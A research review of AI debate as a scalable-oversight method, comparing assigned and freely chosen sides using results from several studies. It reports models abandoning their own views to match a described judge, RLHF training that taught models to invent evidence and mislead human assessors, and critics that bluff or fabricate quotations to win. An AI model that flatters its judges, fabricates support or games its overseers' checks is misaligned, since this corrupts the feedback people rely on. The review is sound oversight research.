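Part of the problem was that Claude 3 Opus refused to help if the prompt hinted at lying or misleading anyone, but argued once the researchers had removed that language. Some debaters conceded instead. One question asked for the number of even and odd palindromes (numbers that read the same backwards) below 12. There are four even ones and six odd ones. The debater defending "10 and 2" first claimed that even numbers are more likely to be palindromes, then called that claim incorrect, and finally admitted that its answer was implausible.

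Mostly, though, the models seem to have been unable to build a good false argument. One consultant claimed that 14 is less than 5. A debater blamed the same result on three different lines of code in turn. Another consultant had to explain why a function that counts sentences beginning with "I" would return 1 for "Hello world", and appealed to the function's "abstract" and "metaphorical" meaning. In the second pilot, the dishonest model still made obvious mistakes after the researchers gave it a doctored step-by-step record of the program running, which was meant to support its answer.

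Training for honesty may have contributed to this inability without making the model openly refuse. The researchers thought that a model trained only to be helpful might lie better, but they didn't have one to test. Either way, the judges' success may not reflect a lasting advantage for the truth, because arguing for a wrong answer is a skill, and a debater trained on assigned sides practises it in half of its debates.

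### Models that are told who the judge is

A model's choice of side can also reveal what it expects to be rewarded for. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested this on questions without an agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. One question was whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military is likely to use for mass destruction.

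Carro and colleagues first measured the beliefs of four models: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model answered 300 questions five times each and then answered reworded versions. They dropped every question on which any model was inconsistent, which left 145. They acknowledge that this is a fairly weak way to measure belief, but it is stricter than the single direct question Kenton and colleagues (2024) used.

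Next, they told each model that its goal was to convince a judge, described the judge, and asked which side it wanted to defend. They wrote the descriptions to conflict with the model's own view. For example, a model that put duty above retribution might face a judge described as vindictive and inclined towards vigilante justice.

When the models were given a description of the judge, they often abandoned their own view for the one they expected the judge to hold. They rarely did so without a description. The difference was statistically significant in both debate and consultancy (p < 0.0001). Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini switched more often when they expected to argue alone, whereas the two OpenAI models switched more often when they expected an opponent. Expecting an opponent therefore didn't reliably make the models argue for what they believed.

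This is probably the clearest evidence that free choice doesn't guarantee sincerity. Nobody had trained these models to win debates, but a prompt that asked them to win and told them something about the judge was enough. No reward was at stake, so this is evidence about the effect of instructions rather than reward. The judge's personality was also fictitious. The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was told to be objective, so the models were adapting to opinions it didn't necessarily hold.

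Carro and colleagues also had all four models argue both sides of every question. Each model earned a higher chess-style rating when it defended what it believed. In consultancy, models also won more often with a side they believed, whether they had chosen it or been assigned it. Carro and colleagues see this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

Another possible explanation for the result is that the judge shared the models' opinions. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, made 24 judgements on each question in one debate format, and on average it chose the same side in 84.5% of them, regardless of which model argued for it. A debater that always took the judge's usual side would therefore have won about 85% of its debates. Being on that side mattered more than debating well, since o3, easily the best debater, won only between 61% and 80% of its debates against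 each of the others. All four models had stable views on the surviving questions, so language models presumably agree on many of them.

*Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, by Zahraei, Wang and colleagues, gives some support to this explanation. The paper found that model judges gave higher scores to a bare assertion that fitted their training than to a well-crafted argument against it, even when told to assess only the rhetoric.

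Carro and colleagues then had GPT-5 compare the arguments each model had written for and against its own belief. GPT-5 rated the arguments against the model's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported (p < 0.0001 for each). If GPT-5 simply preferred the views that models share, one would expect the opposite. So the models may have written better arguments for the side they rejected and lost anyway, because the judge rejected it too. The reward would then favour the belief that debater and judge share, which is reassuring only if that belief is true.

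Carro and colleagues leave the effect of choosing a side on win rates to later work. Since the debate questions have no known answers, the experiment can't show whether the reward favoured the truth.

### Training debaters on both sides

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained models to debate and tested how this affected the advantage of arguing for the correct answer. Two copies of an eight-billion-parameter model debated the same kind of story questions that Michael and colleagues had given to people, again with assigned sides. Each copy gave two speeches, and the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on human verdicts, rated its confidence in each answer.

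Whenever it was the model's turn, Arnesen and colleagues sampled two speeches for the same side and continued the debate from both. They trained the model to prefer the speech that left the judge more confident in the answer that speech defended. Because the training only compared speeches for the same side, it contained no information about which side was better to be on. Each of the two training rounds added 7,512 comparisons, half of which trained the model to defend a wrong answer.

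After training, the model beat its earlier self 82.5% of the time, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points (p < 10⁻⁶). Accuracy would have stayed the same if the model had improved equally at defending true and false answers, so practice on both sides improved its defence of true answers slightly more.

Across all stages of training, the judge was right in 77% of debates. Since the debaters were copies of each other, the true side also won 77% of the time. If the same figure held under free choice, a debater facing a truthful opponent would win half its debates if it told the truth and only 23% if it lied. Arnesen and colleagues had thus trained a model that would usually have done better by being honest, but their rules did not allow it to choose which side to argue.

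The debaters' speeches suggest why the truth did better. The fully trained model quoted 96% more words from the story than the untrained one, and a story usually contains more support for the right answer than for the wrong one, so it was hard to find evidence for lies. Refuting the opponent mattered much less. When Arnesen and colleagues gave the judge speeches by two consultants who hadn't seen each other's arguments, the judge was right 75% of the time, and in debates it was as accurate with one speech per debater as with two. The experiment therefore gives little support to the 2018 proposal's claim that lies are easy to refute.

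These were also weak debaters. In one published transcript, a fully trained model repeats "It's not big, but" dozens of times. A stronger model might find misleading quotations that this one missed.

The same training affected consultants differently. The judge agreed with them 36% of the time before training and about half the time afterwards, but it became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. After training, the consultants quoted 70% less, although that figure varied a lot, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speech had already appeared in their first. They also seem to have adapted to one particular judge. Debaters that did well with the trained judge also tended to do well with an untrained GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98), while for consultants the correlation was only 0.51. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that having an opponent makes tricks less rewarding, because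 an unsupported claim looks worse next to a well-supported one.

### Training a model that picks its own answer

Letting the reward influence the choice of answer doesn't ensure that training will improve that choice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training a model to produce answers people approve of. In the question-answering task, the model read a passage, chose one of two answers and argued for it, much as in open consultancy. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

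Asking people to judge every answer during training would have cost too much, so Wen and colleagues used automatic substitutes. For the questions, they tried one reward model that imitated human verdicts on answers and arguments, and another that imitated general preferences between chatbot replies. They rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

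They then had people assess the models from before and after training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. The false positive rates below cover only problems that both versions of the model got wrong.

| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval | False positive rate before | False positive rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, imitated verdicts | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
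| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The answers and programs were barely more correct than before training. The assessors used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly more time on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they weren't being lazy. The training method worked when Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for correct answers instead of convincing ones. The model became more accurate and misled people far less often when it was wrong.

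The trained model invented more plausible evidence and no longer contradicted itself halfway through an argument for a wrong answer. Its faulty programs became harder to read, so people had to rely on tests, which the programs passed. One of these programs passed every test its assessor wrote but only 27% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58% of the full set but failed the assessor's first test.

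An example with invented numbers shows why a model might learn to make its wrong answers more convincing instead of learning to choose better. Suppose it picks the right answer half the time, and people accept 70% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, for an average reward of 0.55. Raising its accuracy by 10 points would increase the reward to 0.58, while raising the acceptance rate of its wrong answers by 10 points would increase it to 0.60. After that, the same improvement in accuracy would add only 0.02, because right answers would have less of an advantage over wrong ones.

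Roger's condition, that the truth be more convincing than the falsehood, holds throughout this example. We can use it to work out which answer a model should give if the model already knows which answer is true and how convincing each will be. But Wen and colleagues' models, with about seven billion parameters, often didn't know the right answer. Learning to read a long passage better is also harder than learning to sound sure.

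This also makes it hard to say whether their models were lying. Wen and colleagues didn't measure what the models believed. They tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but on their own model it did little better than guessing. Their model may have had no internal sign of deceit to detect because it was confidently wrong. Either way, the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to allow concessions and then penalise lies by detecting them inside the model.

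An opponent might have exposed some of the invented evidence, but an opponent that chooses its own answer can also be wrong. When both debaters in Elasky and Nakasako's experiment had written faulty programs, the judge reached the right verdict only 11% of the time.

### Selecting winners without training

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment tested whether an opponent keeps a model honest when the model writes its own answer. To estimate the effect of training without training a model, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker model scored each pair on how likely the solution was to be right. They then calculated what would happen if the proposer submitted the best-scoring of n solutions drawn at random.

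If N solutions are ranked so that the best has rank N, best-of-n selection picks the one with rank r with probability

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions, the one the judge likes best has a 2% chance of selection when n = 1 and an 18% chance when n = 10. Increasing n therefore imitates stronger pressure to win. Arcadia Alignment could apply the same pressure to the critic by selecting the critiques that most lowered the judge's score.

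The study used 28 problems in programming, visual puzzles and formal mathematics. When the judge saw only the solution, more selection made the programs more convincing and less often correct. Wen and colleagues found the same pattern, but this study used much newer models and no training. On the puzzles, selection instead raised accuracy by about 20 points. Adding a critic reversed the drop in accuracy in programming and reduced it in mathematics. Letting the proposer reply to the critic helped further in programming and the puzzles but hurt in mathematics.

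Selecting the best critiques made no clear difference. If an ordinary critic is enough, a designer wouldn't have to train any model to attack true answers, and much of the objection to assigning one debater to oppose would disappear. But Kenton and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result when they trained the proposer, since their fixed critics were no better than none. The two findings may be compatible, because picking the best of 20 solutions might not be enough to find the arguments that defeat a fixed critic, whereas a long training run gives the proposer time to find them. Arcadia Alignment raise this possibility. Their estimates are also too noisy to rule out a modest benefit from a better critic.

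They also noticed that the critics, which had no private space to reason, often announced a flaw, realised it wasn't one, and tried again. By the time a critic found a real mistake, the judge no longer trusted it, because it had honestly withdrawn its earlier bad objections. Letting the critic think before speaking might solve this more simply than rewarding it for conceding.

### Whether practice at advocacy changes ordinary answers

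Elasky and Nakasako worried that assigning sides could train a model to argue for wrong positions, and that this may make it less honest elsewhere. None of the training results described here shows this happening, but they hardly test it. Arnesen and colleagues' main results cover who won the debates and consultancies, how accurate the judge was and what the speeches contained. Better debating and more quotation don't show whether the model would mislead a user who asked it a simple question.

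Wen and colleagues come closer, because their models gave ordinary answers and became more misleading with training. Some of what the models learned also carried over to new circumstances. Their programs passed tests that assessors wrote afterwards, although training had used only two fixed tests per problem. But the models chose their own answers and were never told to defend an assigned falsehood, so the result is a warning about rewarding persuasion in general.

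The mathematics model that Kenton and colleagues (2026) trained offers some evidence in the other direction. Its solutions stayed about as accurate as they had ever been, even though it was also rewarded, as critic, for persuading the judge that correct solutions were wrong. However, it was still rewarded for solutions that survived criticism, and accurate answers to mathematics problems don't show that a model is honest in other work.

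A direct test would be to train copies of one model on the same questions, assigning sides to some copies and letting others choose, and then ask them all ordinary questions whose answers they knew before training. The test would also need another group of copies that practised persuasion only for answers they believed. Otherwise, if the copies with assigned sides became less honest, nobody could tell whether the cause was defending falsehoods or learning to win arguments.

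## How much training signal is lost when debaters agree or decline?

Copies of a model that choose their own answers will often choose the same one, and then training on the verdict can't teach them which answer to give. If both copies answer "cat" and the judge still names a winner, rewarding the winner makes "cat" more likely and penalizing the loser makes it less likely, so the two effects roughly cancel. The model may still learn which arguments for "cat" work better.

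When a debater concedes or refuses a side, the model loses practice in arguing, because nobody has to find a flaw or answer an objection. The model in the earlier example refuses 80% of false sides and 10% of true ones. If two copies receive opposite sides and decide independently, both accept only 18% of the time (0.2 × 0.9), so 1,000 debates would take about 5,600 questions.

How often debaters concede depends partly on how they are rewarded for it. The critic that Kenton and colleagues (2026) trained conceded often at first but rarely by the end, because its reward favoured only opposition. They also allowed draws in preliminary runs, and those runs did no better than training without a critic. A draw isn't quite an agreement, but this is some evidence that training suffers when a debate can end without a winner.

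### How often two copies would disagree

As an illustration, suppose two copies answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right with probability a, independently of the other. They disagree when exactly one of them is right, which happens with probability

2a(1 − a).

Two copies of a model that choose sides independently disagree less often as the model becomes more accurate. On questions with two possible answers, they disagree 32% of the time if each is right 80% of the time, and 9.5% of the time if each is right 95% of the time. To get 1,000 contested debates, a trainer would need about 3,100 questions in the first case and 10,500 in the second.

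Training takes less compute than one might expect from these numbers, because the trainer can compare the two answers first and skip the debate if they match. The 10,500 questions require 21,000 answers but only 1,000 debates. A shortage of good questions may be a bigger problem than compute.

If debaters' mistakes are independent, they rarely agree on a wrong answer. When one copy of a model with 95% accuracy answers wrongly, its opponent is right 95% of the time, so both are wrong on only 0.25% of questions. Nearly all the skipped debates would have been about answers that were already right, so letting debaters choose their sides would concentrate debate on questions where the model needs correction.

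### Copies that make the same mistakes

Two copies of a model have the same weights and differ only in the randomness of their sampling. In the extreme case, a model with 80% accuracy always gets the same 800 questions out of 1,000 right and the same 200 wrong. It never disagrees with itself, so no opponent challenges any of its 200 mistakes.

Real models' mistakes fall somewhere between independent and perfectly correlated. If ρ is the correlation between the copies' mistakes, the copies disagree with probability 2a(1 − a)(1 − ρ). When one copy is wrong, its opponent gives the same wrong answer with probability (1 − a) + ρa. The table continues the example.

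| Accuracy | Correlation of mistakes | Copies disagree | Questions per 1,000 contested debates | Wrong answers the opponent shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 32% | 3,100 | 20% |
| 80% | 0.5 | 16% | 6,300 | 60% |
| 80% | 0.9 | 3.2% | 31,000 | 92% |
| 95% | 0 | 9.5% | 10,500 | 5% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 4.8% | 21,000 | 53% |
| 95% | 0.9 | 1.0% | 105,000 | 91% |

The last column is more worrying. A trainer can look for more questions, but can't tell from the debaters' agreement whether their shared answer is right.

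*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) gives some idea of how large the correlation can be. When small models made rough numerical estimates, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.73 to 0.91, depending on the data set. Almost no correlation remained after subtracting the average error on each question, which means a model's repeated answers were scattered around a shared mistake. These correlations describe how far off an estimate was, so the corresponding row of the table doesn't apply directly, but they suggest that assuming independence is very optimistic.

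Direct measurements from debates are scarce. In Elasky and Nakasako's coding tests, both GPT-5-mini debaters were right in 82% of rounds, so at most 18% of rounds could have pitted a right answer against a wrong one. Kenton and colleagues (2024) left for future work debates in which both debaters may choose the same answer. A designer would most need to know how often free-choice debaters agree as training progresses, but I know of no published figures on this.

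A debater that reads the other's answer before taking a position may disagree more usefully than one that answers separately. In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, models solved 60% to 74% of problems but correctly classified 76% to 91% of solutions as right or wrong. So a copy of the model that answered can sometimes catch a mistake it might have made itself. But when the critics erred, they mostly endorsed wrong solutions and seldom invented flaws, so a critic that is free to agree will still accept some shared mistakes.

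### What assigned sides cost instead

Assigning sides produces 1,000 contested debates from 1,000 questions, however accurate the model is. But when both copies of the model share a view, one copy in each debate has to defend an answer the model would never give, so roughly half of the model's practice is in arguing for such answers. If the model is right 95% of the time, only about 50 of these 1,000 answers are true.

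The wrong answers may also differ from the mistakes the model makes in use. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. So mistakes tend to cluster on particular tempting options. If an experimenter assigns one of three wrong options at random, only a third of the debates will use the most tempting one, and the rest will train the model to refute mistakes it seldom makes.

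Michael and colleagues avoided this by using the wrong answer that had most tempted human readers. A trainer without an answer key could instead use the model's two most common answers, but this fails when the model always gives the same answer.

A debate with two sides can also be so lopsided that it provides little training signal. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes easy coding problems of this kind. If the true side wins whatever either debater says, each debater gets the same reward on every attempt, so training doesn't reinforce one argument over another.

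In Kenton and colleagues' mathematics model, constant opposition supplied plenty of training signal, but some of it rewarded bluffing. Accuracy also took longer to peak, because about half of each training batch went to the critic's role and the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training with two players stable. In a version with a weaker judge, the critic often made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem.

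### Honest debaters who forget how to expose lies

Agreement between honest debaters also brings back the cycle that worried Irving and colleagues, in which debaters become honest, forget how to criticize lies, and start lying again. In the illustration, as a model improves from 80% to 95% accuracy, the number of contested debates per 1,000 questions falls from 320 to 95 if mistakes are independent, and from 32 to about 10 if their correlation is 0.9. The model would therefore get less practice at criticism as it improved, though nobody knows how much it needs to keep the skill.

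Irving and colleagues imagined one of the two agents going back to lying. In self-play, both copies share the same weights, so a change that makes one more likely to give a false answer does the same to the other. If they give different answers, contested debates return and the model can relearn how to criticise, which is presumably why Irving and colleagues expected the liar to win only "for a while". But if both copies give the same false answer, neither challenges it, and the cycle may not correct itself.

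When discussing attempts to manipulate the judge, Irving and colleagues noted a tradeoff that also applies here. Debate is safer if the agents stay honest throughout training and if an opponent can correct a sudden lapse, but a model that has long been honest may have lost the ability to correct such lapses.

Whether the cycle happens in practice is still unclear. The usual remedy, training against a pool of past opponents, isn't always necessary. The first version of AlphaGo, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, used such a pool, but later versions didn't.

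Kenton and colleagues looked for cycles by matching each player against opponents from 5% earlier and 5% later in the training run. The solver seemed to improve until about 40% of the way through and the critic until about 25%, and the researchers saw no clear cycling after that. This is mildly reassuring, but the critic always earned its reward by opposing, and about a quarter of the solutions were still wrong at the peak, so it always had an incentive to object and mistakes to find. Comparing versions so close together could also miss a slow cycle.

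### Looking harder for disagreement

The easiest remedy is to sample more answers until two of them differ. *AI Safety via Debate* doesn't consider this, but trainers already do something similar. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) describes a method that samples several answers to each question and drops the questions on which every answer earns the same reward. Arcadia Alignment checked their results on 30 questions that their model got right in some but not all of its 50 attempts. Both methods rely on known answers, whereas a debate trainer would only have to notice that two answers differ. Even that can be hard for open-ended questions, because two programs may look different but do the same thing.

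Resampling finds questions on which a model's answers vary, so it doesn't help with confident mistakes. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time, more sampling will never produce a disagreement. Resampling also distorts the training data. A model that gives a wrong answer 5% of the time will defend it in half of the yes-or-no debates left after filtering, unless the trainer gives those debates less weight. The trainer could also give debaters a small bonus for varied answers and phase it out later, but this would encourage new false answers as much as new true ones.

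Using a different model as the opponent should help more. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found a correlation of 0.37 to 0.60 between different models' errors, clearly lower than for two answers from one model. In the illustration, lowering the correlation from 0.9 to 0.6 would quadruple the number of disagreements. Results on the Colombian law benchmark also support using different models. For 98.4% of questions, at least one of 15 models had the right answer, while the best single model scored 90.5% and a majority vote only 84.3%. A debate could in principle make use of a correct minority, which a vote can't.

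But different models may not be equally good debaters, and Irving and colleagues worried that a stronger one could tell lies that a weaker one can't refute. Copies of one model avoid that problem. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models share more of their mistakes, even when different companies built them, so using different models may help less as models improve.

### Forcing opposition on some questions

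A designer could force the second debater to oppose the first on a random share of questions and let debaters choose freely on the rest. Suppose the share is 20% and the copies are right 95% of the time, with independent mistakes. The debaters would then disagree on 27.6% of questions (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.095), and 1,000 contested debates would take about 3,600 questions, compared with 10,500 if debaters always chose freely. In about 650 of those debates, the second debater would attack an answer it agreed with.

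The advantage over resampling is that even a confident, shared mistake has a one-in-five chance of being challenged. But such mistakes are rare. Out of 1,000 questions, 200 would have forced opposition, and the first debater would be right on 190 of them. If the judge wrongly sided with the attacker in just 5% of those 190 debates, it would penalise nine or ten right answers, while there would be only ten wrong answers to catch. This scheme therefore needs a judge who seldom accepts false objections, as does a critic that always opposes.

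A report by Kenton and colleagues on a similar experiment suggests how this could go wrong. Wells and colleagues (2026) started with a model that had already nearly mastered their mathematics problems. Its solutions got more accurate during training, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with invalid objections. This may be partly because the critic had few real mistakes to find, though that experiment also differed in other ways.

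The rules would have to enforce the opposition, because an instruction alone may stop working during training. Kenton and colleagues tried prompting the solver to give wrong answers, but training on the judge's verdicts taught it to ignore the prompt, and it ended up about as accurate as a solver with normal instructions. This is good news about the reward, but it means a designer can't rely on prompting alone to keep producing wrong answers. The designer should also use a forced debater's reward only to improve its arguments, since the debater didn't choose its answer.

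Nobody appears to have tested a mixture of free and forced debates. Elasky and Nakasako list incentives to disagree among their next steps.

### Training the critic separately

Giving the critic its own weights would let it keep its skills while the other model changes. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that two roles in one model may interfere with each other's learning. But separate weights would double the memory needed and would not solve the shortage of mistakes, because a critic that sees only correct answers cannot practise finding errors.

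The trainer could save wrong solutions from earlier in training and keep showing them to the critic. Kenton and colleagues tested part of this idea by training a critic on a fixed set of solutions whose correctness they knew, and it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. When they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly, which they attribute to noisy feedback or a judge that was hard to persuade. Practice on old mistakes might therefore keep a critic good at noticing errors without making it much better at convincing the judge of them.

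The critic would also have to learn to catch new mistakes, as the failure of Kenton and colleagues' fixed critics suggests. A critic with its own weights that keeps training on both old and new mistakes might avoid both problems, but this combination is untested.

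## Does the judge become more accurate?

Comparing rules about sides by training models under each one is expensive, and hardly anyone has done it. In most debate experiments, researchers use a much cheaper method, in which they leave the debaters untrained, give them questions with known answers and count how often the judge is right. These experiments now cover assigned sides, open debate, free choice and proposer-critic debate.

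Accuracy can mislead when the rules about sides differ, though. Suppose a single model's answer is right with probability a, and the judge accepts a right answer with probability h and a wrong one with probability f. The judge is then accurate with probability

a·h + (1 − a)(1 − f).

A judge who accepts 90% of right answers (h) and 70% of wrong ones (f) is right 60% of the time if the experimenter assigns sides evenly (a = 0.5). If the model chooses its side and is right 84% of the time, the same judge is right 80% of the time, despite being no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The difference h − f is 0.2 in both cases. According to *Rate or Fate?*, this difference, J, determines whether training moves a model towards right answers or wrong ones. A protocol meant for training should therefore raise J, even if accuracy stays the same.

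### Sorting existing debates by the model's own answer

Kenton and colleagues (2024) ran a large comparison, with 128 questions from each of nine tasks and about five million calls to models that are now long out of date. The debaters were Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In three of the tasks, only the debaters could read the passage the question was about. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, science and one task with images, the judge had the same information as the debaters.

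When sides were assigned, judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy on every task, though Kenton and colleagues themselves call consultancy with evenly assigned sides a weak baseline. A judge who answers without help is harder to improve on. When judges couldn't see the passage, as in Khan and colleagues' experiments, debate made every judge more accurate than it was without help, except Gemma 7B, the weakest. But judges were more accurate still when they read the passage themselves.

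On the text tasks where the judge could see everything, debate made GPT-3.5 more accurate (p = 0.037) and made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro (p = 0.1). Debate made the weakest and strongest judges less accurate than they were alone. The strongest judge was the same model as the debaters, so it could gain little from their arguments.

For the open formats, Kenton and colleagues reused their existing debate and consultancy transcripts, sorting them by whether the assigned side matched Gemini 1.5 Pro's direct answer. That answer was right on 88% of the questions with a hidden passage, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the questions with images.

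No debater in this study chose a side to win, and open debate had practically the same accuracy as assigned-side debate because both figures came from the same transcripts. The results show how judges treat answers that a model believes, but not which answers a model would pick if it were trying to persuade the judge.

The first published figures for the open formats were also wrong. Roger pointed out that weak judges would have scored higher by trusting the consultant. In response, Kenton and colleagues checked their code and found that it had selected transcripts by the weak judge's direct answer instead of the consultant's. After the correction, weak judges in open consultancy were about as accurate as the consultant, and more accurate than they were in open debate.

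This is less of a success for open consultancy than it sounds, because the judges agreed with the consultant about equally often whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, they agreed with the protagonist less often. They were slightly less accurate when it was right and much more accurate when it was wrong. Some invented numbers show how the less accurate format can still give the better training signal.

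| Format | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | Accuracy if the model is right 84% of the time | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open consultancy | 95% | 95% | 81% | 0 |
| Open debate | 85% | 55% | 79% | 0.3 |

In this illustration, a protagonist would learn something from the judge about which answers are right, but a consultant would not. Both formats let the model keep its own answer, so the improvement comes from having an opponent.

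Kenton and colleagues also compared open consultancy with assigned consultancy, which helps show the effect of letting the consultant choose its side. Judges were about equally accurate in the two formats when the consultant argued for a right answer, but less accurate in open consultancy when it argued for a wrong one. Kenton and colleagues suspect that this is because the model's own mistakes tend to fall on hard questions, whereas assigned wrong answers fall on easy and hard questions alike. The model may also argue more convincingly for a wrong answer it believes. Sorting transcripts by whether the consultant argued for the right answer can't separate these explanations.

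Roger most wanted to see an experiment in which a consultant learns to be convincing. He also suggested a demanding version that adds a small bonus for bad answers. If the model still argued for the truth, the incentive to do so would have to be fairly strong, and the result couldn't just be luck. An easier test would be to sample eight arguments for each answer and submit whichever one the judge finds most convincing. Roger thought this was somewhat unrealistic because it assumes that the consultant can predict the judge perfectly.

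People may also defer to a model that is usually right. *Confirmation bias: A challenge for scalable oversight* (2025) describes two studies in which participants judged answers from a model they knew was usually, but not always, right. The simple protocols it tested had no overall advantage, though in one study, seeing arguments for both answers helped people when the model was wrong. In the other, people became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when they were wrong.

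### Two debaters who write their own solutions

Elasky and Nakasako let every debater choose what to defend. In their main format, two copies of a model each wrote a solution to the same problem, then argued about both solutions for two rounds. A weaker model from the same family judged each solution (GPT-5-nano for GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-4B for Qwen3-8B). The problems were programming tasks from BigCodeBench+, where tests can check the solutions, and visual puzzles from ARC-AGI. In the matching consultancy format, each model defended its solution without replying to the other.

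They also tried a format with one solution and a critic, and they ran every format both with ordinary speeches and with the best of four. This gave 16 comparisons between debate and consultancy. Debate did worse in 11, tied in four and did better in one.

The gap between consultancy and debate was largest for GPT-5-mini's programs. Consultants got the judge to accept 39% of wrong programs, while debaters got it to accept 90%. When both programs were wrong, the judge reached the right verdict 62% of the time after consultancy and 11% after debate. Without speeches, the judge accepted 30% of wrong programs.

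Elasky and Nakasako think that a judge who watches two confident debaters answer each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right. In consultancy there is no such exchange, and the judge stays more sceptical. The judge's assumption would do no harm with assigned sides, because the experimenter makes sure that one side is right. When debaters choose their own sides, both may be wrong. The rules let the judge reject both, but it seldom did.

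Their preliminary data suggest a slightly different mistake, in which the judge tends to declare both solutions right. The 90% figure fits this mistake better. If it counts each wrong program separately, the judge must usually have accepted both programs when both were wrong, because accepting only one would give a rate of around 50%.

This tendency is easy to miss when the debaters are good. Both GPT-5-mini programs were right in 82% of the programming rounds, so a judge who always approved both would have been right 82% of the time. On the puzzles, both solutions were right in only 44% of rounds. With Qwen3-8B, both answers were right in 67% of programming rounds and 6% of puzzle rounds.

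Compared with verdicts based on the solutions alone, two consultants changed only 4.6% of verdicts, while two debaters changed 21%. Of the verdicts that debate changed, 76% changed for the worse. Out of 1,000 verdicts, debate therefore made about 160 worse and at most 50 better, lowering accuracy by at least 11 percentage points.

Choosing the best of four speeches helped debate on the puzzles. In the format with one GPT-5-mini solution and a critic, the judge's accuracy rose from 72.6% to 80.1% in debate and fell from 78.0% to 75.0% in consultancy. This was the only result in which debate beat consultancy. Elasky and Nakasako think it suggests that training debaters might help, but call the idea speculative because selecting speeches can't improve the solutions. On the programming tasks with one solution, the same selection slightly favoured consultancy.

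### Faulty tests

By May, Elasky and colleagues blamed the 90% figure on faulty programming tasks rather than a weakness in debate. They ran an automated check on BigCodeBench, the source of BigCodeBench+, and found problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. One task asks for a series of dates that includes both the first and last day. For 1 to 10 January, that makes ten dates, but the test expected nine. Both debaters wrote programs that produced ten, and the judge was marked wrong for approving them.

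Even a few tasks with faulty tests could distort the false positive rate, because correct programs that fail those tests are counted as wrong. If faulty tests caused both GPT-5-mini programs to fail on 5% of tasks, those tasks would make up more than a quarter of the 18% of rounds in which at least one program failed.

This is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Without speeches, the judge accepted only 30% of the programs that failed the same tests, so debate must have changed its verdict on many of them. According to Elasky and Nakasako, the February experiments also used tasks that they had already cleaned once. Repeating the debates between two solutions on the newer version would settle the question, but no such result appears to exist.

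### A critic that may agree

In their May 2026 study, Elasky and colleagues used only the proposer-critic format, with two copies of one model arguing and a weaker model judging. Each copy gave two speeches after the critic took its position. The baseline was open consultancy with the same solution. The problems were 976 programming tasks from CodeContests+ and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2.

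Elasky and colleagues measured the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well it handles right and wrong solutions. For the wrong solutions, precision is the share of rejected solutions that really were wrong, and recall is the share of wrong solutions that the judge rejected. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The same calculation gives an F1 for the right solutions, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. If a judge accepted every solution from a proposer that was right 60.8% of the time, the judge's accuracy would also be 60.8%. But its macro-F1 would be only 0.378, because its F1 for the wrong solutions would be zero.

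Debate raised macro-F1 on three of the five pairs of models and made no significant difference on the other two. Elasky and colleagues report that false positives, as a share of all verdicts, fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points on the three pairs that improved. The table shows false positives as an approximate share of wrong solutions instead, so the fall looks much larger there.

| Proposer and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 (points) | Wrong solutions the judge accepts after consultancy | After debate | Wrong solutions the critic accepts |
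|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 61% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 49% | 22% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 70% | 47% | 51% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 42% | 42% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 38% | 43% | 37% |

For the three successful pairs, the judge ended up about as easy to fool as the critic. That is an improvement, but Claude Opus 4.6 as critic still endorsed half of the wrong solutions from its own copy. Critics attacked a correct solution in less than 2% of puzzle debates and 3% to 11% of programming debates.

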